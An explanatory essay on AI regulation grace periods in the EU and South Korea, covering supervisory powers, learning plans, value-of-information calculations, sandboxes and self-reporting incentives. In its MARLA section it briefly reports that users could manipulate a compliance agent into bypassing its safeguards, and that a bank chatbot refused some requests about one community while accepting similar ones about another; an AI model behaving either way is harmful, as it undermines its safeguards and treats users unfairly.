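# What supervisors should learn during grace periods before AI rules can be enforced

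## What a grace period suspends and what stays in force

During a grace period, a rule exists but the authorities cannot yet enforce some or all of it, or have agreed not to. Legislators and ministries grant one when they expect companies to need time to adapt, and sometimes because the authorities are still working out how the rule should apply. The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, the first two comprehensive AI laws, both came with grace periods. The EU's ran from August 2025 to August 2026 for companies that develop the most capable models. South Korea's began in January 2026 and is still running.

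During a grace period, the supervisor (the public body that oversees compliance) cannot force companies to answer its questions, even though they already have some obligations under the new rule and their models keep getting more capable. It can still learn a good deal about dangerous capabilities, safety tests and incidents. How much it can learn depends first on what the authorities have postponed.

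### Duty, investigatory power and sanction

A law of this kind has three parts, and legislators can postpone each separately. The **duty** is what the company must do, such as assess the risks of its model. **Investigatory power** is the supervisor's authority to compel documents, answers or access to a model. A **sanction** is a fine, restriction or withdrawal order for a breach.

A town that lowers the speed limit on its main road can give drivers a grace period in three ways. If the new limit starts next year, nobody is breaking it yet and the police have nothing to measure. If the limit starts today but the cameras stay off, fast drivers are breaking the law, but the police learn of it only from neighbours, crashes and drivers who own up. If the cameras run but the police send warning letters instead of fines, the town knows within a month how fast people drive, at what hours and on which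 bends. Drivers pay no fines in any of these cases and may not notice the difference, but only the cameras show the police how people drive along the whole road.

Investigatory powers need some sanction behind them, or companies can simply refuse to cooperate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned clients, after the EU's powers had taken effect, that ignoring a request for information, answering it inaccurately or withholding access to a model can lead to fines. A legislature that wants its supervisor to learn during a grace period would therefore suspend the fines for breaching the main duties but keep those for failing to cooperate with investigations, which neither the EU nor South Korea did.

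Duties also differ in how much information they give the supervisor while nobody can enforce them. Under a duty to notify or report, companies send information to the supervisor without being asked, but records kept under a record-keeping duty stay in the company's files, and the supervisor can't use them until someone has the authority to request them.

### The EU's year of duties without powers

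The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which are the companies that develop the models and place them on the market. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes general-purpose models as able to perform many different tasks and serve in a wide range of tools, including AI agents. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples.

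A few of these models carry systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples are cyberattacks, disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, loss of human control over AI, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights. Nobody can measure these risks directly in a new model, so the EU uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations.

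Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that, during that year, providers of the most advanced models had to notify it when they knew they were developing such a model and had to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. Wilson Sonsini also lists model evaluations, the tracking and reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity protection among these duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model also needed technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

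The AI Office could not compel a provider to hand over documents or open a model for testing. It could not order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It also could not impose fines until August 2026, when it gained the power to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Much of what the AI Office saw that year came through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs the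 Safety and Security chapter gives the AI Office a model report describing the model's risks, the company's evaluations of them and its safeguards. The Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, as the European Commission stresses in its questions and answers about it, but it does mean that someone outside the company can read how the company assessed its risks. Most of the relevant providers signed.

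The AI Office also learned from what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discussed how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks. The Commission regards these dialogues as its first tool of choice and expects to continue or even intensify them now that it has enforcement powers. During the grace period, though, a provider that gave vague answers risked little more than displeasing the AI Office.

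Companies that did not sign the Code had to show compliance another way. In its July 2025 guidance on signing the Code, the European Commission told them to explain how their measures met the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It added that they might face more requests for information and for access to their models. Until August 2026 this was mostly a warning about the future, because the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer its requests.

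Even these arrangements did not cover models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, which providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring into line. The AI Office can therefore demand documents today about a model released in September 2025, while the same company may not yet have to provide any for one released that July. Providers replace their leading models quickly, so this gap probably does little to limit what the AI Office can learn about the newest capabilities. It matters more where products still run on older models.

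### What the AI Office promised to companies that signed

The AI Office's lack of powers was set by law. The Office also made a promise to signatories of the Code, and the wording of that promise changed within weeks.

In its July 2025 questions and answers, the European Commission wrote that if signatories did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" during the first year. The office would assume good faith and help them reach full compliance. From 2 August 2026, the Commission would enforce all the obligations, with fines.

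The Commission wrote those lines before it had explained how a company could sign. Its guidance on signing, which dates from between 10 July and 1 August 2025, is more guarded. It says the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider signatories to have broken their commitments. The guidance keeps the assumption of good faith but omits the clause about not reproaching signatories for violating the Act. The Commission said it would be patient because the Code was new and some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place.

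The earlier promise covered both the voluntary commitments and the binding law, and it left the AI Office no discretion for a year. Under it, a company lawyer could reasonably have advised that admitting to a half-finished safeguard was safe. The guarded version covers only the commitments, and it leaves the AI Office free to distinguish between a security upgrade that is under way and a risk assessment that nobody has started. The Commission did not withdraw the earlier text, which was still online in a copy last updated on 20 July 2026, so a signatory could find both versions for practically the whole year.

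A cautious lawyer would have planned around the weaker promise. The Commission also did not settle in either text whether it could later hold a signatory's disclosures during the year against that signatory. This was arguably the most important question for a company deciding how much to tell the AI Office.

### High-risk systems: when the duty itself moves

The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI inside certain regulated products. For these systems, the EU postponed the duties themselves. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* records that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for the listed uses would have begun six days later. They now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The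 duties on general-purpose models did not change.

Supervisors learn least under this arrangement. A supplier that has never tested its recruitment software for risks is not in breach of the high-risk rules before December 2027, and has nothing to report under them. If an official calls to ask about the software, the supplier does not have to answer. Companies that prepare early may be glad to show their work, but they are unlikely to be the ones the supervisor should worry about.

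### South Korea: from deferred fines to deferred fact-finding

The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act have applied since it took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, describes the main ones. Companies must tell users in advance when they use generative or "high-impact" AI, the Korean category for uses that seriously affect people. Operators of high-impact AI need risk management plans, human oversight and records. Developers of very large systems may also have to identify and reduce risks. The criteria for these systems include training compute above 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's figure), state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

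The Ministry of Science and ICT, which supervises the law, is deferring fact-finding investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Because the deferral is the ministry's own policy, the ministry has kept a power in reserve that the AI Office did not have until August 2026. But the exception depends on harm, so the ministry has no clear ground to investigate a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, even if it could learn a lot from one.

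The ministry first planned a narrower deferral. *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the ministry turned down calls to suspend the duties and offered a grace period on fines. The plan included consulting and financial support for companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. At a parliamentary audit the following month, the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga pressed the ministry to relax the provision on fact-finding as well as the one on fines, arguing that both could hinder industrial development. Asia Business Daily quotes the ministry's reply that it was considering a grace period. In November, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* still promised relief only from fines. By 21 January 2026, the day before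 the law took effect, the relief also covered investigations, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026).

Most of what the ministry sees comes through a help desk. The desk had received 461 online queries by late September, according to the Korean newspaper report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned whether a system counts as high-impact. The queries are useful evidence of where the law confuses people, but they show very little about what the models can do or how well anyone has tested them. They also come from companies that care enough to ask.

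Some of the confusion is about who owes a duty at all. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported an example that the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave at a seminar in November. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, so the law does not apply to it. Kang did not endorse that reading but asked for clearer rules to exclude it. Without fact-finding, the ministry has no easy way to learn how many banks have adopted this reading.

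The deferral could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, the ministry has given no public sign that it has decided whether to end it then or extend it. The government is also rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the guidelines are late, investigations could resume before companies have the new criteria.

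The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Duty applies from | Investigatory power from | Sanctions from | What the supervisor can see before it has powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models that reached the market on or after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Notifications, model reports, incident reports, answers in dialogues |
| EU: general-purpose models already on the market before that date | 2 August 2027 | In practice, 2 August 2027 | In practice, 2 August 2027 | What providers volunteer |
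| EU: high-risk systems, listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Not before the duty | Not before the duty | Published material, voluntary answers |
| EU: high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not before the duty | Not before the duty | Published material, voluntary answers |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2027 at the earliest, except for grave harm | 22 January 2027 at the earliest, except for grave harm | Help-desk queries, public notices and labels, cases of grave harm |

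### Time to prepare, time to learn, and the charge of a moratorium

Governments give two reasons for grace periods, and the more familiar is time to prepare. Chambers' legal guide *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* describes the Korean ministry's aim as letting companies adapt and minimising disruption. The AI Office also acknowledged that signatories might need time, and it used the year to build the structures and skills it would need for enforcement.

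The other reason is time to learn. The Korean ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to review possible improvements to the Act and its guidelines, and has said it will supplement its transparency guidelines during the grace period, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). The Commission expects to update the Code based partly on experience with applying the EU Act.

These reasons support different kinds of postponement. If companies need time to prepare, it is fair to delay fines and perhaps the duties themselves. The case for sparing companies questions is weaker, though inspections do take up small firms' time. A supervisor that needs time to learn has good reason to keep asking questions. If a ministry justifies a grace period by the need to learn but suspends its own fact-finding, it gives up much of its means of learning.

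In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree of September 2025, Min, a privacy lawyer, called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Min quoted ministry documents in which officials described the aim of the deferral as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", and pointed out that the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $22,500.

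"Moratorium" is too strong if it means that companies owe nothing, because the duties still apply and the ministry can intervene after grave harm. Min was more accurate about enforcement, especially once the ministry extended the deferral, which had covered only fines when Min wrote, to include investigations. The small size of the fines weakens part of the complaint, since a year's relief from a $22,500 penalty changes almost nothing for a large developer. Deferring investigations is a greater loss to the public because it takes away the ministry's chance to find out how companies behave.

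Min expected meaningful oversight to come instead from South Korea's data protection law, whose enforcement agency has strong powers. The EU offers a partial precedent. In January 2026, midway through the AI Office's year without powers, the Commission opened a formal investigation into the platform X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images had appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the investigation was opened under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A grace period in one law does not suspend the powers in related laws, and it would help a supervisor to list those powers when the period starts.

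## Choosing what to find out before enforcement begins

A supervisor that cannot compel answers depends on companies' goodwill, and its staff have time to read only a limited number of model reports. It makes the best use of that goodwill and time if it starts with the decisions it must make when the grace period ends, then identifies the facts that could change them. It can record these in a **learning plan**, a short document that links each decision to a question, a source of evidence and a date.

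A 2018 law requires many American federal agencies to write plans of this kind. NRC's *Evidence Building Plan (Learning Agenda)*, a page from the US nuclear regulator, lists the required contents: questions, data, methods, steps, and any obstacles, including legal limits on access to data. A supervisor in a grace period would have many obstacles to list.

Broad questions are hard to use. *A Guide to Developing Your Agency's Learning Agenda*, written for American government agencies by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, gives the example of a fictitious department that wants to know how to reduce public nuisances. No study could answer that, but the department could find out whether a $300 fine has reduced littering over ten years. Similarly, "Are the most capable models safe?" is too broad, but a supervisor could find out whether providers finished their cyberattack tests before release.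 The guide's plans cover at least four years and are reviewed every year. In a twelve-month grace period, a review every month or two would make more sense.

### The decisions that wait at the end

One such decision for the EU was whether to change its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

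MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published six studies in October 2025, on subjects including training compute, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, so the Commission did have evidence to work with. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note, reports that by February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. That order is awkward because the case for changing a compute threshold depends partly on whether something else, such as test results or the number of users, would pick out risky models better.

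A supervisor also needs procedures and guidance before it can use its powers well. The European Commission has adopted a regulation on how it will evaluate models, select independent experts and conduct proceedings that may end in fines. During a grace period, it could learn, for instance, how long an outside expert needs to test a model properly.

Once enforcement begins, a supervisor has to choose whom to inspect first, and in a small office the effects of a bad choice will last for months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

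### From a decision to a date

For each decision, the supervisor should write down what it would decide today and a fact that would change that decision. For example, a supervisor that would keep the compute threshold might change its mind if several models trained with less compute did as well on cyberattack tests as models above the threshold. To find out, it can run the same tests on models just above and just below the threshold. It can take a first look using public and downloadable models, without needing any provider's agreement.

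Supervisors also need a baseline, a measure of how things stood at the start. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on their procedures. Its *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) calls variation the key to learning, because agencies learn by comparing periods or places with different rules. To compare periods, they need data from before the change.

A grace period allows an unusual comparison between the time before the duties apply, the time when they apply without enforcement, and the time when they can be enforced. If the AI Office knew how many days providers spent on safety tests before each release in all three periods, it could estimate how much the duties changed testing time and how much the threat of fines added. The estimate would be rough, because the models also changed a great deal over that time. ACUS also warns that companies that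 adopt a practice voluntarily may differ from those that a mandatory rule would reach. The signatories of the Code of Practice are volunteers, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of other providers.

The date in the plan is the day the supervisor needs the answer, which is some time before the decision because officials have to draft and consult.

The table below shows a hypothetical plan for a twelve-month grace period. Elicitation, in the third row, means trying to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. A serious incident, in the fifth, is an event involving an AI model that causes harm severe enough that it must be reported.

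| Decision | Finding that would change it | Evidence | Baseline | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: keep the compute threshold? | At least three models below it match the weakest model above it on cyberattack tests | Same tests on public models on both sides of the line | Scores in month 1 | Month 8 |
| Capabilities: which risk should guidance cover first? | Downloadable models reach a level in one risk area that only closed models had at the start | Tests by a public institute every two months | Gap between closed and downloadable models in month 1 | Month 6 |
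| Evaluations: require outside evaluation? | More than one provider evaluation in ten proves inadequate | Reruns of a sample of providers' tests with stronger elicitation | Each provider's first model report | Month 10 |
| Evaluations: whom to inspect first? | A provider releases models before finishing its tests | Release dates set against test dates in model reports | The provider's previous release | Month 11 |
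| Incidents: what must guidance define? | Providers disagree on whether the same event is a serious incident | Ten invented cases, which every provider classifies | Answers in month 2 | Month 7 |
| Incidents: ask for near misses too? | Press and researchers describe near misses that no provider mentioned | Comparison of public accounts with providers' reports | Public accounts from the year before | Month 10 |

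Only the reruns and the ten invented cases need much new cooperation from providers. Supervisory dialogues, in which officials question a firm repeatedly and follow up on its answers, can fill some of the gaps. The supervisor can also specify in the plan which findings would justify ending the grace period early or extending it.

### What an answer is worth

Officials will think of more questions than they can pursue. One way to rank them is by value of information, a method from decision theory. Minelli and Baio (2015) explain in *Value of Information* that a study is valuable to the extent that it reduces uncertainty and so prevents wrong decisions. By 2015, NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service, had promoted and used the method for more than a decade.

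The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the method to chemical testing. EPA (2023) calculates the benefit of a test as the expected cost of deciding on present knowledge minus the expected cost of deciding after the test. The agency then subtracts the price of the test from this benefit.

In an invented example, a supervisor must decide for each model whether to require an outside evaluation. Requiring one results in a loss of 10 and, to keep things simple, removes the risk. Without one, the loss is 100 if the provider's own evaluation is inadequate and zero if it is adequate. The supervisor believes that 8 percent of providers' evaluations are inadequate.

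Given what the supervisor knows now, not requiring an outside evaluation has an expected loss (the average over many such models) of 0.08 × 100 = 8. Requiring one has a loss of 10, so the supervisor would not require it.

Now suppose auditors can check the provider's evaluation first. They catch 80 percent of inadequate evaluations and wrongly flag 10 percent of adequate ones. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 models:

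- 80 models have inadequate evaluations. The auditors flag 64 of them and miss 16.
- 920 models have adequate evaluations. The auditors wrongly flag 92 and clear 828.

The auditors flag 156 models, of which 64 (41 percent) have inadequate evaluations. The expected loss on a flagged model is therefore 41, so it is worth paying 10 for an outside evaluation. Of the 844 unflagged models, 16 (about 1.9 percent) have inadequate evaluations. The expected loss on an unflagged model is about 1.9, which is less than the price of an outside evaluation.

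The supervisor pays 156 × 10 = 1,560 for outside evaluations and loses 16 × 100 = 1,600 on the models the auditors missed. The total is 3,160, or 3.16 per model, compared with 8 per model without the audit. The audit is therefore worth up to 8 − 3.16 = 4.84 per model. Even a perfect audit would be worth only 7.2 per model, because the supervisor would still pay 10 for each of the 8 percent of models that need an outside evaluation.

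Much depends on the prior, the supervisor's belief before the audit, which was 8 percent here. Writing *p* for the prior, the expected loss for a supervisor who acts on the audit is

10 × [0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)] + 100 × 0.2*p* = 1 + 27*p*.

Without the audit, the expected loss is 100*p* or 10, whichever is smaller.

| Prior | Best choice without audit | Expected loss without audit | Expected loss with audit | Value of audit |
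|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not require | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2% | Do not require | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 5% | Do not require | 5.00 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 8% | Do not require | 8.00 | 3.16 | 4.84 |
| 10% | Either | 10.00 | 3.70 | 6.30 |
| 20% | Require | 10.00 | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| 30% | Require | 10.00 | 9.10 | 0.90 |
| 40% | Require | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The audit is worth most when the prior is 10 percent, because the supervisor then has no reason to prefer either commissioning an outside evaluation or skipping it. This is also why the sample plan uses one evaluation in ten as the finding that would change the decision. Below about 1.4 percent, even a flag would not justify an outside evaluation, and above about 33 percent, even a clean audit would not justify skipping one. Outside that range the audit is worth nothing, because the supervisor would do the same thing whatever the auditors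 found. If each audit cost 2, only models with a prior between roughly 4 and 26 percent would be worth auditing.

A larger possible loss does not always make an audit more valuable. If an inadequate evaluation caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a model that passed the audit would still have an expected loss of about 19. At the 8 percent prior, the supervisor should then require an outside evaluation for every model, whatever the audit found, so the audit would again be worth nothing. For the gravest risks, supervisors may do better to prepare to require outside evaluations than to rely on a fallible audit.

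Minelli and Baio caution that the results depend on modelling choices, such as whose costs to count. The problem is worse for AI, where nobody has a well-founded figure for the loss from a catastrophe. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which assumption most affects the decision than for its exact result. It also treats each model separately, but a provider that tests one model badly probably tests its others badly too, so an early audit may be worth more than 4.84.

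Speed also has value. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compared a five-day animal study with the traditional two-year rodent study. The short study supports an assessment in less than a year, while the traditional process can take several. EPA presumed that the quick method was less certain, yet preferred it in most scenarios. EPA was judging its own method, but researchers at the agency and elsewhere had already reached a similar result with five hypothetical tests. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) found that making a test five times faster or cheaper could matter more than making it five times more certain.

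Price and colleagues give the example of a ten-year test that costs $5 million and leads to the right decision 90 percent of the time. Over a 20-year horizon, with a 3 percent discount rate, it costs $0.85 million for each year of correct decisions. By the same formula, making the test always right would lower that figure to about $0.76 million, while finishing it in one year would lower it to about $0.39 million. Delay probably matters even more with AI models, which providers replace far sooner than manufacturers replace chemicals. But Price and colleagues also found that certainty matters about as much as speed and cost when a decision depends on small differences in risk. A supervisor could use quick tests to choose whom to inspect and save the slow ones for setting a threshold.

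### Getting an answer into the rules

Findings are of little use if they stay with the people who made them. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), which has a co-author at the AI Office, proposes a cycle for carrying findings from companies to regulators under the AI Act. The name stands for map, assess, report, learn and adapt. Lawyers and engineers turn a legal requirement into tests, run them, and report the results in a form that others can compare. Regulators then combine the lessons from many reports and revise guidance, standards or, eventually, the law. Buscemi and colleagues stress that people also learn from the translating, testing and reporting themselves, and lose those lessons if they keep only the compliance result.

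In one of two pilots, the team tested a Luxembourg bank's customer chatbot for bias. They began with seven demographic categories and had eleven after a workshop with the bank's customer service staff. The staff sketched more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German, which the team turned into thousands of test runs. They found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot refused some requests about one community as inappropriate and accepted similar requests about another, a difference nobody had designed the test to find.

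The other pilot involved an Italian start-up, Covenance, whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. Legal experts from an EU project played the part of the national authority. The tests showed that users could initially manipulate the agent into bypassing its safeguards, and that it performed differently in English, Italian and French. The company had to pay for the computation, which limited how much the team could test. The team also had no data protection specialists, so it had to assume what the correct answers were.

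Buscemi and colleagues state that the pilots do not show that MARLA improved the outcome, because neither included a controlled comparison. No finding from either pilot became a rule. The bank fixed its own chatbot, and the paper describes how the point about computing costs would reach the AI Office but does not report that it did.

The team acknowledges that the cycle also fits general-purpose models less well. It relies on national authorities to gather lessons from many companies, whereas the AI Office deals with the providers of these models directly. The team suggests that the AI Act's Scientific Panel might fill the gap, but this is uncertain because the panel can only advise. Around the start of enforcement in August 2026, the European Commission reported that the panel's 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time, which was too late to help much during the grace period.

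### Ten years of financial sandboxes

Financial regulators have the longest experience of relaxing rules to learn. A **regulatory sandbox** is in effect a grace period for a few volunteers. The regulator watches selected firms test a product for a limited time, with fewer rules or less risk of enforcement. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries followed. The AI Act also provides for sandboxes. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that participants escape administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

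Firms benefit from joining a regulatory sandbox. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a study of the British scheme, found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering, compared with firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviewed ten years of sandboxes and found little evidence about any other effects. Figures on funding and patents do not show whether regulators became better at their work or whether customers gained.

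Allen also gives reasons to doubt that regulators learn much from sandboxes. Firms that already comply don't need one, and firms that think the law does not apply to them stay away, so regulators see neither. Officials who have chosen a firm may start to want it to succeed, and may be reluctant to share what they know with other regulators. When sandbox terms ran out for Canadian crypto firms that still could not comply with securities law, regulators made the exemptions permanent instead of closing the firms down.

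Supporters of sandboxes share some of this criticism. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues for better-designed AI sandboxes, but concedes that American federal financial programmes mostly gave approvals case by case and did not use what they learned to improve rules. At least ten US states created sandboxes for financial technology, and most struggled to attract applicants.

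Allen has criticised sandboxes for years, and a lack of research on what regulators learned does not prove that they learned nothing. The stronger point is that regulators may not need to relax rules to learn. A 2019 report for a United Nations adviser on financial inclusion, which Allen cites, found that regulators did not need live testing to resolve most of the questions that sandbox tests raised. Nearly two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox requires. These findings give AI supervisors a reason to assign their limited staff to well-chosen questions before relaxing rules for anyone.

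### How learning plans fail

A supervisor under pressure to show progress will be tempted to count meetings because they are easy to count. When the Financial Conduct Authority assessed its own sandbox in 2017, it based its satisfaction with consumer protection partly on having worked with firms on tailored safeguards, as Allen notes. That work shows effort, but not whether customers were safer. In its short account of the EU's grace period, the European Commission likewise mentions that the AI Office received information and held dialogues, but gives no findings from them. Confidentiality may be part of the reason. In the supervisor's internal plan, at least, each row should end with an answer, even if it is "still unknown".

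Supervisors also tend to focus on the questions that companies are happy to answer. A provider may give a long presentation on its tests for biological risks because those went well, and the officials leave having learned nothing about cyberattacks. If supervisors write their questions before the first meeting, they can at least see which ones the provider avoided. They should also list the companies that never came to a meeting, such as any Korean bank that thinks the AI law does not cover its loan software.

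Negative results can go missing without anyone noticing. Buscemi and colleagues conclude from the financial experience that regulators should set their objectives in advance and keep negative results. Suppose a supervisor tests twenty models below the compute threshold and finds dangerous skills in one. If its staff circulate only that case, their superiors may lower the threshold because of a rare exception. A provider's report of no incidents is also a result, but the supervisor still has to find out whether there were no incidents or nobody was looking for them.

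A supervisor should drop a question, however interesting, if it would act the same way whatever the answer. For the same reason, it should skip the audit at a prior of 1 or 40 percent. A few basic facts, such as which models are on the market, are worth collecting anyway because so many decisions depend on them.

If applied too strictly, though, this test would make the supervisor miss risks it had not thought of. Doug Sarro found, in research Allen describes, that the Canadian regulators tended to act on the risks of crypto platforms only when these resembled familiar ones or had already caused serious harm. A supervisor could keep some staff time, perhaps a day a week, for looking into oddities that fit no row of the plan, and add a row for any that a decision turns out to depend on.

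## When leniency brings safety problems to light and when it hides them

Some of the most useful facts in a learning plan are known only to the company, such as a safety test that went badly or an AI agent that nearly did damage. A supervisor without the power to demand this information will learn it only if the company volunteers it. Supervisors often encourage companies to do so by promising leniency. Sometimes this works, but some promises have helped companies hide problems for years.

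Whether leniency brings safety problems to light or hides them depends largely on what the supervisor is lenient about. A food inspector who hears of a broken fridge in a restaurant can waive the fine, give the owner until Friday to repair it, skip the next visit, or let the owner write 4°C in the temperature log whatever the thermometer shows. These are leniency on fines, deadlines, inspections and honest reporting. An inspector who waives the fine or extends the deadline still knows about the fridge. One who skips the visit may never learn of the next fault, and one who accepts a false log knowingly gives up the temperature readings that could reveal it.

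Leniency on fines can be conditional, as in an **amnesty**, where a firm gets reduced or no punishment if it reports its own problem. It was unconditional in the EU's year without enforcement, when providers of general-purpose models escaped fines whether or not they reported their problems. Leniency on the truth is usually **forbearance**, where the authority does not require a firm to recognise or correct a known or suspected problem. Neither the EU nor South Korea gave companies permission to mislead.

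### Why a company would report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the basic theory. An authority checks people at random with probability *p*, and those it catches breaking the rule pay a sanction *s*. Anyone who breaks the rule and doesn't report it therefore pays *ps* on average. Those who report themselves pay a smaller amount, *r*, with certainty. People who care only about the average cost will report if *r* is no more than *ps*.

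If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, breaking the rule costs as much on average as before, so nobody has a new reason to break it. The authority also no longer has to inspect firms that report themselves. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the authority inspects one firm in ten. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If all 200 report themselves, it inspects one in ten of the other 800, which takes 80 inspections.

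The scheme depends on those 80 inspections. If the authority stopped checking, *ps* would be zero and nobody would accept even a small fine for confessing. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best probability of inspection is always above zero.

Reporting also brings legal fees, extra staff work and awkward questions from customers. Suppose a provider has found a breach that could bring a €15 million fine, and the supervisor has a 10 percent chance of discovering it unaided. The expected fine for staying silent is 0.1 × €15 million = €1.5 million. If reporting costs the provider €0.5 million, it is better off reporting if the supervisor would fine it less than €1 million.

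| Chance that the supervisor finds the breach unaided | Expected fine for silence | Reporting pays if the charge is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.15 million | No charge is low enough |
| 3.3% | €0.5 million | €0 |
| 10% | €1.5 million | €1 million |
| 20% | €3 million | €2.5 million |
| 50% | €7.5 million | €7 million |

Large providers have more at stake. Under the AI Act's 3 percent limit, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so a 1 percent chance of discovery could mean an expected fine of up to €3 million. Actual fines may be far below the maximum.

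If a company faces no fine, staying silent costs it nothing, reporting still costs €0.5 million, and the supervisor has no fine to waive. This was roughly the position during the EU's grace period. A provider whose breach would continue past the end of the grace period had some reason to report it, or at least to fix it in time. But a provider that had a near miss in November 2025 that left no trace had no financial reason to report it, though it might still have done so out of conscience or to stay on good terms with the AI Office.

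Kaplow and Shavell offer several explanations for why people don't report their own violations. The discount for confessing may be too small. People may underestimate their chance of being punished, or know that it is low. They may also not realise that they have broken a rule, which matters a great deal for AI.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

A provider may not know that its model can help with a cyberattack until someone has spent weeks testing for it. The same problem arises in pollution control, where the rules are so technical that a factory has to investigate itself to learn whether it complies. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, cite one oil company's estimate that four Texas plants had 140,000 points to monitor for leaks.

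They also describe how the brewer Coors reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found itself. Other companies could conclude that looking for their own violations might lead to fines.

Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that a firm that has looked for a problem is more likely to get caught with it, because its investigation leaves memos for an inspector to find and employees who might talk. In one of their examples, the chance of getting caught is 30 percent for a firm that has looked and 15 percent for a firm that has not.

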